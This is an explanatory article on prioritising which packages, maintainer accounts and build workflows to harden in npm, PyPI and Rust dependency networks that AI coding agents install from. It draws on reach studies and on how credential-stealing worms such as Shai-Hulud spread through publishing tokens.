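# Which Nodes to Harden First in the Dependency Networks That AI Agents Draw On

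## The network and what it means to harden a node

A software dependency network is the set of links that forms when programs reuse one another's code. Developers publish reusable code on registries, which are public services where anyone can download it. The code is published as packages, each with a name and numbered versions. The best-known registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. In *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries*, Kaplan and Qian (2021) noted that both asked new publishers for little more than a verified email address.

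Most packages depend on other packages, which depend on others in turn. Someone who installs one package therefore runs code by many people they have never heard of, and an attacker who takes over a widely used package can reach the software that depends on it.

AI agents now install packages too. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands and editing files. An agent install is any installation of a package, tool or model that an agent chose or started, whether or not a person approved it.

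### One task, from prompt to running code

Suppose a user asks a coding agent for a small web service. The agent picks a web framework and runs `npm install` with the framework's name. If the command doesn't specify a version, npm, a package manager (a program that fetches and installs packages), normally installs the one that the publisher has tagged "latest", according to its documentation. Anyone who can publish that package can therefore change what the next such command installs.

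Each package lists the packages it needs, called its dependencies, usually with a range of acceptable versions. In npm's notation, `~1.0.4` accepts later bug fixes and `^1.0.4` accepts new features as well, up to but not including version 2. A range can therefore accept code that nobody has written yet. The package manager chooses a version that fits each range, reads that package's own list, and continues until nothing is missing. A package that arrives this way, through another package, is a transitive dependency. In *Small World with High Risks*, a study of npm, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) reported that the Express web framework brought in 47 other packages.

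A lockfile limits this by recording the exact versions a project installed, which npm keeps using as long as they still fit the ranges. But a new project has no lockfile, and an existing lockfile has no entry for a package the agent is just adding, so the first install is still exposed.

Until recently an npm package could also run commands during installation, before anyone had used it. These install scripts have legitimate uses, mainly compiling code for the user's machine. GitHub, which runs npm, announced in July 2026 that version 12 of the npm program blocks dependencies' scripts unless the project explicitly allows them (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). Two rival package managers, pnpm and Bun, had done this earlier. For people who have upgraded, the change closes the fastest route to running hostile code, but the installed packages still run as part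 of the program when the agent starts the web service to test it. JavaScript does not separate the privileges of one package from another's, as Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out, so a small helper for formatting text can read files and open network connections just as the whole application can.

Python differs in that determining a package's dependencies can mean running code the package chooses. Some PyPI packages come ready-built, and others come as source code that the installer, pip, must first build. pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains that pip has to build these source distributions just to determine what else they need. Building means installing further packages and then running a build program that the package names. Zahlman, in *Python packaging*, warns against using pip even to download or "dry-run" an untrusted source distribution, because the build can run arbitrary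 code.

The agent may also need a tool, such as a browser for checking the finished page. Many agent applications connect to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The MCP setup guide has the application start a server with `npx`, an npm command that fetches a package and runs it immediately. A flag in the command confirms the installation automatically, and the server runs with the user's permissions. Anthropic's quickstart for its coding agent, Claude Code, starts a browser-control server the same way and explicitly requests the latest version.

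In these setups, a person typically has to approve the agent's use of the server's tools. That approval covers what the agent does through the server, but not what the server's own code does once it is running. Blocking install scripts also helps little when the purpose of the command is to run the package. Some servers run remotely, at a web address. These install nothing on the user's machine, but the operator can change the server's behavior at any time. Agents can also load skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, often with scripts.

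The web service may also need a model of its own, for example to sort incoming messages. Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, can load one by name with a single line of code. This fetches the model's weights (its learned numbers) and configuration from the company's model hub, a service that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* states that downloads take the newest version unless the user asks for a specific one. Older weight files use Python's pickle format, which can run code as it loads, while the newer safetensors format does not. Some models also need custom code from their own repository, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the setting that permits it, `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), who studied this practice across five model-sharing platforms, call it a critical security concern.

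### Which way the links point

A dependency graph is a network whose nodes are packages and whose directed links run from each package to the packages it needs. Harm spreads in the opposite direction. If A needs B, a bad version of B hurts A.

This example uses six invented packages to show how to count. The package *server* needs *router* and *logger*, which both need *strings*. The package *cli* needs *logger* and *dates*. The six packages have four maintainers, the people who can release new versions.

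| Package | Maintainer | Needs directly | Package reach | Implicitly trusted packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *strings* | Ana | nothing | 4 | 0 |
| *logger* | Ben | *strings* | 2 | 1 |
| *dates* | Ben | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| *router* | Chen | *strings* | 1 | 1 |
| *server* | Chen | *router*, *logger* | 0 | 3 |
| *cli* | Dana | *logger*, *dates* | 0 | 3 |

Package reach is the number of packages that depend on a given package, directly or transitively. For *strings* it is four, because *router* and *logger* depend on it directly and *server* and *cli* depend on it through them. Implicitly trusted packages are all the packages that a given package brings in. Anyone who installs *server* trusts *router*, *logger* and *strings*, probably without having looked at any of them. These definitions come from Zimmermann and colleagues, but other papers sometimes swap them. Kaplan and Qian, for instance,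 describe package reach as the number of transitive dependencies that a library has.

Both columns add up to eight because they count the same pairs of packages, so their averages are always equal too. The useful information is in the individual values, and which column to read depends on the reader's goal. Someone protecting npm as a whole needs to know that *strings* reaches four packages. A company that installs only *cli* needs to know about the three packages it depends on and can ignore *router*.

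The same two counts exist for maintainers. Maintainer reach is the number of packages that depend on at least one package a given maintainer can publish. It is the size of MR(m), the union of PR(p) over every package p that maintainer m can publish, where PR(p) is the set of packages that p reaches. The union counts each package only once. Ben's *logger* reaches *server* and *cli*, and his *dates* also reaches *cli*, so his reach is two. Ana's is four, Chen's is one and Dana's is zero.

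A package's implicitly trusted maintainers are the people whose accounts could alter what it installs. For *server* they are Ana, Ben and Chen. For *cli* they are only Ana and Ben, since Ben publishes two of the three packages underneath. Dana maintains *cli* itself, but the formal definition counts only the packages below. Counting packages and counting people can give different results in practice. If Ana split *strings* into ten tiny packages, everyone who depends on it would trust nine more packages but no more people.

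Reach counts packages, not machines. Dana's *cli* has a reach of zero but could still have a million users, and an agent that installs it gets whatever Dana, or someone using her account, has published.

### The other kinds of node

Packages are the nodes that most studies count, but each of them also depends on things that a list of dependencies never shows.

The most important kind of node is the publishing account, meaning a person's or automated system's right to release new versions of a package. Harm spreads from an account to every package it can publish, and then to everything that depends on those packages. On npm, this right is separate from access to the source code. Zimmermann and colleagues describe attacks through an npm account that leave no trace in the public code repository.

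Many projects release through a build workflow, an automated job that tests, packages and often publishes the code. A workflow that runs code submitted by strangers can expose its publishing credentials to them. Under trusted publishing, a project releases from an approved workflow with short-lived credentials instead of a stored token. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but it makes control of the workflow as valuable to attackers as control of an account.

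Tool registries list MCP servers or skills for agents to find. The official MCP Registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as a preview, holds descriptions that point to packages stored elsewhere, such as on npm. Maintainers supply the descriptions, other catalogs copy them, and moderators remove malicious entries after someone reports them. A bad entry can therefore do harm by sending agents to the wrong package, even if no legitimate package has changed. Model hubs are more like package registries, in that accounts upload files and users download the newest version. A compromise of the companies or projects that run these registries and hubs could reach everything they serve.

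### Three ways harm arrives

An accidental vulnerability is a mistake in honest code. In 2026 CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that Transformers versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 could fetch a model's remote Python file and write it to disk before checking whether the user had agreed to remote code. A flaw like this can sit in many programs at once, but an attacker still has to find and exploit each of them, and counting the programs it reaches overstates the danger. Kaplan and Qian cite a report in which 73.3% of outdated client programs were safe because they never used the vulnerable part. The remedy is to update quickly.

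A malicious release is a version that someone has deliberately poisoned. *npm's defaults are bad* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests. The attacker first published a harmless version of a new package, *plain-crypto-js*. Eighteen hours later, the attacker published a second version containing malware, and then a compromised release of axios that listed the new package as a dependency. An install script gave anyone who installed that release a remote-access program. In its simple form, such an attack reaches only those who install the bad version before someone removes it, and it misses projects whose lockfiles hold them to an earlier one. Waiting helps, so some teams use a cooldown, a rule against installing new versions until they have been public for a set time. But waiting is the wrong response to an accidental vulnerability.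 According to npm's documentation, its own cooldown setting can keep a project on a vulnerable version when the fix is too new.

A package worm is malicious code that steals publishing credentials where it is installed and uses them to infect more packages. According to GitHub, recent attacks usually begin with a compromised maintainer account or build workflow. The attackers then search for credentials and use any they find to publish new malicious releases.

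A worm can spread without following the dependency links. Suppose one starts in Dana's *cli*, which has a reach of zero. Ana installs *cli* on the laptop where she keeps the token for publishing *strings*. The worm takes the token and releases a poisoned *strings*, which exposes *router*, *logger* and *server*, though none of the four depends on *cli*, directly or transitively.

Whether such an outbreak grows depends on its reproduction number, the average number of other accounts that each compromised account compromises. If this number is below 1, the outbreak dies out.

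### The decision

Hardening a node means lowering the chance that it is compromised or that its compromise spreads to others. GitHub has done both at npm this year. Since June, it has made what it calls high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react before a thief can publish. It has also blocked install scripts, which makes it harder for a bad release to run on other people's machines.

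Nobody can harden every node. A foundation may have money for a dozen security audits, a registry may have a small team, and a company may have one engineer with a few days to spare. Each has a fixed budget and has to decide which nodes come first. Epidemiologists face a similar choice when vaccine is short. Their answer, targeted immunization, is to protect the nodes that matter most for spread rather than nodes picked at random.

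Which nodes those are depends on their reach, how likely each one is to be compromised, and how much a given protection would change that likelihood. Suppose there is money to secure one account among the four maintainers. Ana's has twice the reach of Ben's, but if she already signs in with a hardware key and he still uses a password that leaked years ago, the money is probably better spent on Ben's.

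## Measuring how much depends on one package or one maintainer

Anyone can calculate reach from public data, because the registries publish each package's dependencies and, in npm's case, which accounts can release it. Researchers have used this data to map npm, PyPI and Rust's package registry, and in every map a tiny share of packages or people accounts for a large part of the dependence. The top-ranked packages and people change with what the researchers count, so anyone using a ranking to decide where to spend money should know how it was made.

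### Building the graph from registry metadata

Each npm release has a metadata file that lists its dependencies. Anyone can download this metadata for every release, so Zimmermann and colleagues could build their graph without installing any packages. They made one node for each package name and counted only regular dependencies as links.

Finding a package's reach then means tracing these lists backward from the package to everything that needs it, until no new names turn up. Finding a maintainer's reach also requires the registry's record of which accounts can publish each package.

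The walk is mechanical, but someone has to decide which links go into the graph. The first difficulty is that packages gain and drop dependencies from one release to the next. Most recent studies use only the latest release of each package. That suits agent installs, which often fetch the newest release, but it misses projects that still run older ones. Using every release ever published keeps links that packages dropped years ago. The difference can be large. Zimmermann and colleagues reported 4,543,473 links among 676,539 packages, or 6.7 per package, but put the average number of direct dependencies in 2018 at 2.8, probably because the total includes links from older releases.

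Even a graph of latest releases is approximate, because npm chooses versions project by project and merges duplicates where it can. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, therefore regard an exact count of dependents across npm as generally impossible. They also narrow the definition to fit malicious releases, counting a package as exposed only if the last link on the way to the compromised package "floats", meaning that it accepts new versions automatically. If *router* required one exact version of *strings*, a malicious new release of *strings* could not reach *router*, though it could still reach *server* through *logger*.

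Development dependencies are packages that only a package's own developers install, such as test tools. Zimmermann and colleagues normally leave them out because installing a package does not install its development dependencies. Suppose *cli* needs *dates* only for testing. The reach of *dates* then falls from one to zero, yet a poisoned *dates* would still run on Dana's laptop, where she may keep her publishing token. In July 2018 an attacker hijacked a maintainer's account and released a malicious version of *eslint-scope*, part of a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. To estimate how far that attack could spread, Zimmermann and colleagues had to include direct development dependencies. By this wider count, the package's reach was over 100,000, and 347 other packages had a higher reach.

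This choice can also distort comparisons between registries. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) counted the dependencies of 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems. The npm projects averaged 83.7 dependencies and the PyPI projects 10.2. The npm count included development dependencies and peer dependencies, which are packages that a plug-in expects its host project to supply. The count for Java's Maven registry included only what a project needs to compile and run. Maven projects had 24.7 transitive dependencies for each direct one and npm projects had 4.3, which Arafat presents as a surprising finding about npm. Part of the gap may come from the counting rule, since listing test tools as direct dependencies lowers npm's ratio. The total counts for Maven and npm are almost the same. Fifty projects is also a small sample for numbers this scattered, as npm's standard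 deviation was 134.6, well above its average.

Optional dependencies raise a similar question on PyPI, where a package can list extras that pip installs only on request. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) counts optional dependencies, which increases the measured reach of packages that many projects could use but few install.

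Reach leaves out private projects whichever links are counted, because a company's internal software appears in no registry. Thousands of commercial websites may therefore depend on a package with a small measured reach. He et al. weight packages by downloads to account for this, but warn that npm's download data are noisy and inconsistent. A company can identify its own dependencies from its lockfiles, but nobody can do this for every company.

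### What the 2019 study found on npm

The study by Zimmermann and colleagues is still the fullest account of reach on npm. It covered 676,539 packages, 199,327 maintainers and more than five million releases, but its data end in April 2018, and npm was nearly six times as large five years later.

Installing an average package meant trusting about 80 other packages and 40 maintainers. The average number of direct dependencies grew slowly, from 1.3 per package in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, while the transitive total grew much faster. The 10,000 most popular packages relied on fewer maintainers, about 20 each on average, although 643 of them relied on more than a hundred.

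The study put average package reach, the number of packages that depend on a given package directly or indirectly, at about 230. As in the six-package example, this should equal the average number of trusted packages, which the study put at 80, so one of the two figures probably leaves some packages out. The discrepancy matters little here, because a hardening budget goes to the packages with the greatest reach. The top five each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry.

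Attackers did not need the top five. In a separate 2018 incident, someone persuaded the maintainer of *event-stream* to hand over publishing rights. That package had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 others matched or exceeded it. The pool of attractive targets was also growing quickly:

| On npm | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages that reach at least 10 others | about 9,500 | about 24,500 |
| Maintainers who reach more than 10 packages | 2,152 | 10,534 |
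| Maintainers who reach more than 10,000 packages | 59 | 391 |

Many of these maintainers reach the same packages. To measure their combined reach, Zimmermann and colleagues started with the maintainer who reached the most packages, then repeatedly added whoever brought in the most new ones. Twenty maintainers were enough to reach more than half of npm, and each one after that added little. This method does not always find the best possible group, so fewer than 20 may have been enough to reach half. Securing those 20 accounts would not make half the registry safe, because most packages also depend on other maintainers.

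The researchers therefore simulated a defense in which npm vetted its most influential maintainers by checking their identities, training them and making sure they used two-factor authentication. They removed each vetted person from the count of people a package has to trust. Vetting about 140 maintainers halved the average count, and vetting about 600 brought it below five. Vetting packages instead of people gave a similar but slightly slower gain, with about 300 packages needed to halve the number trusted. It also looked like more work, since reviewing a single new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would have meant reading over 100,000 changed lines of code.

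These results support starting with accounts, since the 140 maintainers were fewer than one in a thousand of all maintainers. But the simulation treats a vetted maintainer as perfectly safe, and vetting does not stop every theft. It also weights all packages equally, including hundreds of thousands that hardly anyone uses. Its maintainer data comes from npm's list of publishing accounts, which do not always correspond to individual people. One of the largest accounts, *types*, was probably shared by several Microsoft developers. The list also omits contributors who can change a project's source code but cannot publish to npm, so the researchers call their maintainer figures a lower bound.

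### Newer measurements of npm

Two later studies use the same collection of npm data, from September 2023, when the registry held 3,946,361 package names. He and colleagues built a graph of 1,566,434 packages and 7,873,239 links from the latest release of each package. They measured the damage from compromising package *a* as a share of downloads:

impact(*a*) = downloads of all packages exposed through *a* ÷ downloads of all packages on npm

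The 1,000 packages with the greatest impact averaged 1.93%. npm served about 12 billion downloads a day in 2024, so a compromise of one such package could affect roughly 230 million downloads a day. These are downloads, not people or machines, since a single automated build system may download the same package hundreds of times.

The measure still accounts for how much packages are used, which plain reach leaves out. If *cli* had most of the downloads in the six-package example, *dates* would be among the most dangerous packages to lose, even though only *cli* depends on it.

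Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, took a random sample of 1,077,946 packages and looked for known vulnerabilities in everything each one installs. They found that 61.3% of packages had at least one dependency and 21.6% had at least one known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network. Half of the roughly 2.15 million cases came from 23 flaws, and a single flaw affected 24,882 packages. Many of the affected packages may never run the vulnerable code. Still, a few widely shared packages account for most of the inherited vulnerabilities, which matches the concentration that older studies found by other methods.

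Neither study recalculated maintainer reach, so the figures of 391 and 20 maintainers date from 2018. The numbers had been rising steeply, and nothing in the newer package data suggests that the concentration has eased. Percentages of packages reached also depend heavily on the denominator. The graph of He and colleagues holds fewer than half the names then on npm, probably because it omits packages with no links. A package that reaches 100,000 others reaches 6.4% of that graph but only 2.5% of the registry.

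### Reach combined with maintenance on PyPI

Tsakpinis and colleagues built the most recent map of PyPI, with 718,750 packages and 2,070,814 links, from data they collected in February 2026. To find where money and help for maintainers would do the most good, they combined reach with a measure of how well maintained each package is.

That measure comes from Scorecard, a security-rating tool from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its "Maintained" check gives a project between 0 and 10 points for its recent activity, meaning code changes and work on reported issues over the past 90 days. The impact of a package *p* is then

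E(*p*) = Δm(*p*) × n(*p*)

where Δm(*p*) is the change in the package's maintenance score and n(*p*) is its package reach plus one, because the package itself counts too. The researchers calculated every package's impact twice. In the improvement scenario the score rises to 10, and in the regression scenario it falls to 0.

The two scenarios, raising a package's score to 10 and letting it fall to 0, can give very different rankings. Imagine a well-kept package with 50,000 dependents and a score of 9, and a neglected one with 8,000 dependents and a score of 0. Raising the well-kept package to 10 gains 50,001 points. Raising the neglected one gains 10 × 8,001, or 80,010, so it ranks first despite having fewer dependents. If the well-kept package fell to 0, the loss would be 450,009 points, while the neglected one is already at 0 and would lose none.

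Tsakpinis and colleagues added packages from the top of both lists and needed 730, or 0.1% of PyPI, to cover about 80% of the total impact in each scenario. None of 10,000 random sets of the same size came close. Total impact counts pairs of packages, so a project with 60 dependencies is counted 60 times, and projects with long dependency lists dominate the total. Covering 80% of it therefore does not mean that the 730 packages affect 80% of PyPI.

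The researchers then scored three existing ways to support open-source software. Tidelift shares subscription income among packages according to what its customers use. Ecosyste.ms runs funds for widely reused projects. GitHub Sponsors lets people and companies donate to developers, and the researchers counted a package as supported if its repository's owner had received at least one donation.

| Set of packages | Number | Share of impact, improvement | Share of impact, regression | With a single maintainer |
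|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the impact model | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 42.6% |
| Tidelift, fully supported | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 23.7% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | 26.2% |

The comparison favors the model's own set, because the researchers chose those packages to score well on the measure they then used to judge all four sets. The sets also differ greatly in size, and Ecosyste.ms does well for a set of 97 packages. These factors don't as easily explain the result for GitHub Sponsors, whose donors support 28 times as many packages as the model selects but cover about a third as much improvement impact. People give to projects they know, and many important packages are little known.

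The study models maintenance rather than attacks, so its formula has no term for the chance that someone steals an account or for how quickly anyone would notice a bad release. In the improvement scenario, a package with a perfect maintenance score has zero impact however many others depend on it, yet it might be an attacker's best target. Someone worried about attacks should keep the study's reach term but replace the maintenance term with an estimate of the likelihood of compromise.

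The single-maintainer column also needs care. Of the 730 packages, 311 had one maintainer, but the researchers counted owners of GitHub repositories, not PyPI publishing accounts. They counted one maintainer for a repository owned by an individual and the organization's members for one owned by an organization, though many of those members may have no right to publish. Relying on one person is a clear weakness if the concern is that they will quit. The effect on account theft could go either way, since there is only one account to steal but nobody else to spot a strange release.

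A funder could find contact details for 96.6% of the 730 packages on the list, but only 33.6% link to a donation page.

### Reach, PageRank and downloads as rankings

PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, is a common alternative to reach. A package scores highly if other high-scoring packages depend on it. Each package divides its score among its dependencies, so being one of two dependencies of a popular framework counts for more than being one of fifty. Reach counts every dependent equally. Download counts don't use the dependency graph and instead measure use, including use by private projects.

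These rankings often differ. Tsakpinis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between PageRank and downloads on PyPI, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. PageRank's correlation with their own impact measure was 0.17 for improvement and 0.28 for regression.

However, correlations across the whole registry can mislead decisions about where to spend. Most of the 718,750 packages have few or no dependents, so their relative order doesn't affect anyone's budget. Agreement is better at the top of the list, which is the part that matters. Of the 730 packages with the highest PageRank, 425 were also in the impact model's 730. The PageRank set covered 69.7% of improvement impact, against 80.0% for the model's set, and slightly more regression impact, at 84.6% against 82.2%. So PageRank does well at finding packages whose decline would hurt many others, and less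 well at finding those where help would make the most difference. Security is closer to the regression case, since the fear is that a sound package will become unsafe.

PyPI's operators dropped download statistics from their service because they doubted the statistics were reliable, partly because of automated downloads and caching. Anyone can also inflate a package's count by downloading it repeatedly, which is a problem if the ranking guides which packages get protected. An attacker can inflate reach too, by publishing empty packages that depend on a chosen one. Weighting dependents by their downloads makes it harder to manipulate the ranking with either method alone.

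He and colleagues compared ways of ranking npm packages by simulating a defense. They assumed that the maintainers of a chosen set of packages would pin their dependencies to exact versions, review each update and accept only the safe ones. They chose the packages in five ways: by downloads, by number of direct dependencies, by betweenness (a measure of how many dependency paths run through a package), by downloads times direct dependencies, and by downloads times betweenness. The last worked best. With 100 packages chosen this way, the average share of downloads hit by an attack on a top-1,000 package fell by 30%. It would have fallen by 76% if npm had let packages pass their complete set of pinned versions on to their users.

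Betweenness identifies packages that are well placed to stop a bad update from spreading, and these are not always the packages whose compromise would do the most damage. In the six-package example, *strings* has the greatest reach, but its betweenness is zero because it has no dependencies, so no path runs through it. *logger* lies on paths from *server* and *cli* to *strings*, so its maintainer is well placed to stop a bad *strings* update from going further. Funding for update reviews should therefore go to packages like *logger*, and funding for account security to packages like *strings*. The simulation is also optimistic, since it assumes that defenders catch every malicious update immediately, and the paper presents it as a first exploration.

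### Counting developers and packages together

Many developers work on several packages that depend on one another, so one person's absence can weaken a dependency chain at more than one point. *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Schueller and Wachs, 2022) includes this risk in a model of the Rust ecosystem based on the dependency network as of January 1, 2022, and the previous year's code contributions. In an earlier snapshot, the 100 most downloaded Rust libraries had only 59 different lead developers.

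In the model, a library needs both active contributors and working dependencies. Its risk of failure is

F = 1 − √(*c* × *d*)

where *c* is the share of its contributions that came from developers who are still active and *d* is the share of its direct dependencies that still work. If half of the contributions came from people who have left and a third of the dependencies have failed, the risk is 1 − √(1/2 × 2/3), or about 42%. The researchers removed one developer at a time, updated each library's risk, passed the change on to the libraries above it, and repeated this until nothing moved, which took about 20 rounds. They weighted the result by each library's share of downloads.

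The ten most important developers accounted for 43% of the total risk across all these removals. To rank libraries, Schueller and Wachs made each one immune to failure in turn and measured how much the total risk fell, which they call risk transmission. The top ten libraries accounted for 22% of the total. Some of them, such as *rand* and *syn*, were not among the top 100 by number of transitive dependents, so a ranking by that number alone would overlook several important libraries. Among the 1,000 libraries with the most dependents, the correlation between the two measures was about 0.54.

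The researchers also tested the rankings as rules for allocating developers, by adding one developer to each library at the top of a list. The table gives the average cut in modeled risk across all budgets up to the size in the heading.

| Ranking used to choose libraries | Up to 10 developers | Up to 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk transmission | 14.8% | 45.3% |
| Transitive dependents | 11.2% | 28.0% |
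| Downloads | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| GitHub stars | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Random choice | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Ranking by risk transmission comes first partly because the same model is used to define and evaluate it, so the order of the simpler rankings is more informative. For budgets of ten or fewer, ranking by number of dependents beat ranking by downloads. The two were level at around 20, and for larger budgets downloads were well ahead, nearly matching the full model. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, were almost useless at every budget a small funder could afford.

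This model describes developers leaving, and account theft works differently. A library barely suffers when a developer who made 2% of its contributions leaves, but a thief who takes over that developer's publishing account can release a malicious version as easily as with the lead developer's account. A model of attacks would therefore treat a library as exposed if any one of its accounts or dependencies is compromised, whatever share of the work each represents. It would also need a list of who can publish, whereas Schueller and Wachs used a list of who wrote code. Their result about overlap should still apply. If one person holds accounts on several packages in the same chain, ranking the packages separately will understate the value of securing that person's accounts.

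### When part of the graph is missing

All of these rankings assume a complete or nearly complete graph. But a company that wants to know what its own agents depend on may have records for only some of its projects. Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, tested how much such partial records reveal.

One simulation study generated 1,620 artificial networks, each with 100 origins (equivalent to packages with no dependencies) and a large set of outcomes (equivalent to finished products). It picked outcomes at random and traced everything each one needed, much as a company might read the lockfiles of some of its projects. Tracing 7.24% of the outcomes was enough, on average, to find 90 of the 100 origins. Getting a stable ranking of the links between nodes required tracing 87.7% of the outcomes.

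Niu and colleagues call a sample's ranking "stable" if its correlation with the true ranking was at least 0.90 at that sample size and at every larger size they tried. With 90% of outcomes traced, the correlation was 0.991 among the links they had found and 0.925 across all links. The second figure is lower because they gave a score of zero to any link the sample had not revealed. A partial record can therefore rank the links it contains well and still be a poor guide to the full set.

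The 87.7% should not serve as a target for everyone, because it comes from artificial networks and concerns links, ranked by the number of origin-outcome pairs that each one joins. The same study also tested Bioconductor, a real collection of software for analyzing biological data, with 2,030 packages and 9,496 links. Tracing 283 of its 1,416 end products, about 20%, revealed fewer than a third of the links. Yet when those links were ranked by how many of the sampled products relied on them, the top 5% caused 99.6% as much damage to the unsampled products as the best possible choice from the same links. That is one sample from one network, but it suggests that finding the few worst links takes far less data than ordering all of them.

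A random sample of a company's projects is unlikely to miss the most common packages, but the order in which it ranks the rest is mostly luck. Suppose the company samples 200 projects. If 40% of all its projects use a certain package, the share in the sample will usually be within seven percentage points of that. A package used in 1% of projects has a 13% chance of being missed altogether, and one used in 0.2% has a 67% chance.

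Agent installs create gaps of this kind. When an application starts a tool server with `npx`, the package does not enter the project's lockfile, and whatever an agent installs in a temporary container disappears with the container unless something logs it. The study sampled outcomes at random, but these gaps are unlikely to be random, because a company that reads only lockfiles will systematically miss whatever its agents fetch at run time. If agents favor different packages than people do, even the top of the ranking could be wrong.

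A company can fix this by logging the name and version of every package its agents install, including those they run once and discard. Until it has such a log, it should treat its ranking as a shortlist. A package that appears in nearly every project the company can see belongs near the top, but the difference between fortieth and sixtieth place is not worth spending money on.

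## How stolen publishing credentials spread a compromise

Reach follows dependency links, so it is the right measure for accidental flaws. The vulnerabilities that Robinson and colleagues counted spread only from a package to the packages that use it. A package worm also spreads through publishing accounts, as the one in the earlier example did from Dana's *cli* to Ana's *strings*.

### From one install to the next release

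Microsoft described how ChainDrop, a worm, spread through npm in August 2026. When someone installs an infected package, the malware searches the machine for credentials. If it finds an npm token, it checks whether the token can publish packages without a second login factor. If so, it lists every package the account can publish, adds a copy of itself to the newest version of each, and publishes the result as the next patch version. Anyone who installs one of those versions is exposed in turn.

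In this way, a developer who installs one malicious formatting tool may expose the users of forty unrelated packages. The attacker doesn't need to do anything after the first release. Microsoft found that many of the malicious releases matched no change in the project's repository, so someone who reviewed the code there would have seen nothing wrong.

Malware can also publish packages without a stored token if it runs inside a build workflow that has trusted publishing rights, which it can use until the job ends. The releases then carry valid provenance, a signed record of which workflow built a package and from what source. Versions of the worm from 2026 also use stolen GitHub access to plant settings files in the victim's repositories. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that these files restart the malware when someone opens the project in the VS Code editor or starts a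 Claude Code session in it, so the next victim doesn't have to install anything.

### The network of accounts

A network of publishing accounts helps show where a worm can spread. A link runs from one account to another if the second account's machines or build workflows install something the first account publishes. Unlike dependency links, these links point in the direction that harm spreads.

Three of the four maintainers from the earlier example are enough to show the difference. Ana publishes *strings*, Ben publishes *logger* and *dates*, and Dana publishes *cli*.

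| If this account releases malware | This person installs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | *logger* needs *strings* |
| Ana | Dana | *cli* needs *strings*, through *logger* |
| Ben | Dana | *cli* needs *logger* and *dates* |
| Dana | Ana | Ana uses *cli* as a tool on her laptop |

The packages form a chain, with *cli* depending on *logger*, *logger* on *strings*, and *strings* on nothing, but the accounts form a loop from Ana to Ben to Dana and back to Ana. A worm that starts with any of the three can reach the other two. If Ana cleans her laptop and replaces her token, but reinstalls *cli* before Dana has withdrawn the bad release, the worm can infect the laptop again and steal the new token.

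Packages rarely depend on each other in a circle, but developers use one another's tools every day. The link from Dana to Ana isn't in any package's list of dependencies. Such links are hard to map from public data because outsiders don't know what Ana has on her laptop.

A link passes on a compromise only if someone installs the malicious release before it is removed, the malware runs, and the machine holds a usable credential. Adding up the probabilities on an account's outgoing links gives the expected number of accounts it would compromise directly. If each link in the table passed on a compromise 30% of the time, that number would be 0.6 for Ana and 0.3 for each of the others.

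Postman, which makes software for testing web services, has documented one such link. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* describes an automated build that ran on November 24, 2025 in a repository without a proper lockfile and installed infected packages from AsyncAPI, an open-source specification project. The build had access to an npm token that could publish a number of Postman's packages, 17 of which accepted a token without a second login factor. Over the next fifteen minutes, the worm published three infected versions of each of the 17. Either a lockfile or a stricter setting on those packages would probably have stopped the worm from spreading this way.

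### The two waves of 2025

Shai-Hulud, the first npm worm of this family, followed two related attacks that did not replicate themselves. According to Krebs on Security (2025), attackers added credential-stealing code to the *nx* development toolkit in late August, and a phishing campaign targeted npm maintainers in early September.

The worm altered its first package, which UpGuard identifies as *rxnt-authentication*, at about 17:58 UTC on September 14. It is less clear how the attackers got into the account that published it, though the phishing campaign is an obvious candidate. For each token it stole, the worm infected the 20 most popular packages that the token could publish. On September 16, Krebs reported at least 187 infected packages, including 25 from the security company CrowdStrike. By then, a researcher tracking the worm had seen no new ones for about six hours.

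GitHub learned of the attack on the day it began. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) states that the company removed "500+ compromised packages" and blocked uploads containing known traces of the worm. That is well over twice Krebs's count, but GitHub's figure probably counts versions, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

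The second wave, Shai-Hulud 2.0, began on November 24 with flawed build workflows. Aikido, a Belgian security company, found that PostHog, a product-analytics company, had a workflow that ran code submitted by strangers. The flaw had been there for 74 days. AsyncAPI had added a similar workflow in early September.

| November 24, 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:16 | First infected releases, including 36 AsyncAPI packages |
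| 04:11 | Infected PostHog releases |
| 05:00 | Postman's build installs infected AsyncAPI packages |
| 08:05 | Postman staff report odd publishing activity |
| 08:32 | Postman revokes the stolen token |
| 09:30 | PostHog has deleted its bad releases and revoked the tokens |
| 11:46 | npm removes the AsyncAPI releases |
| 15:56 | npm removes the last infected Postman releases |
| 18:00 | Last infected package that Datadog observed |

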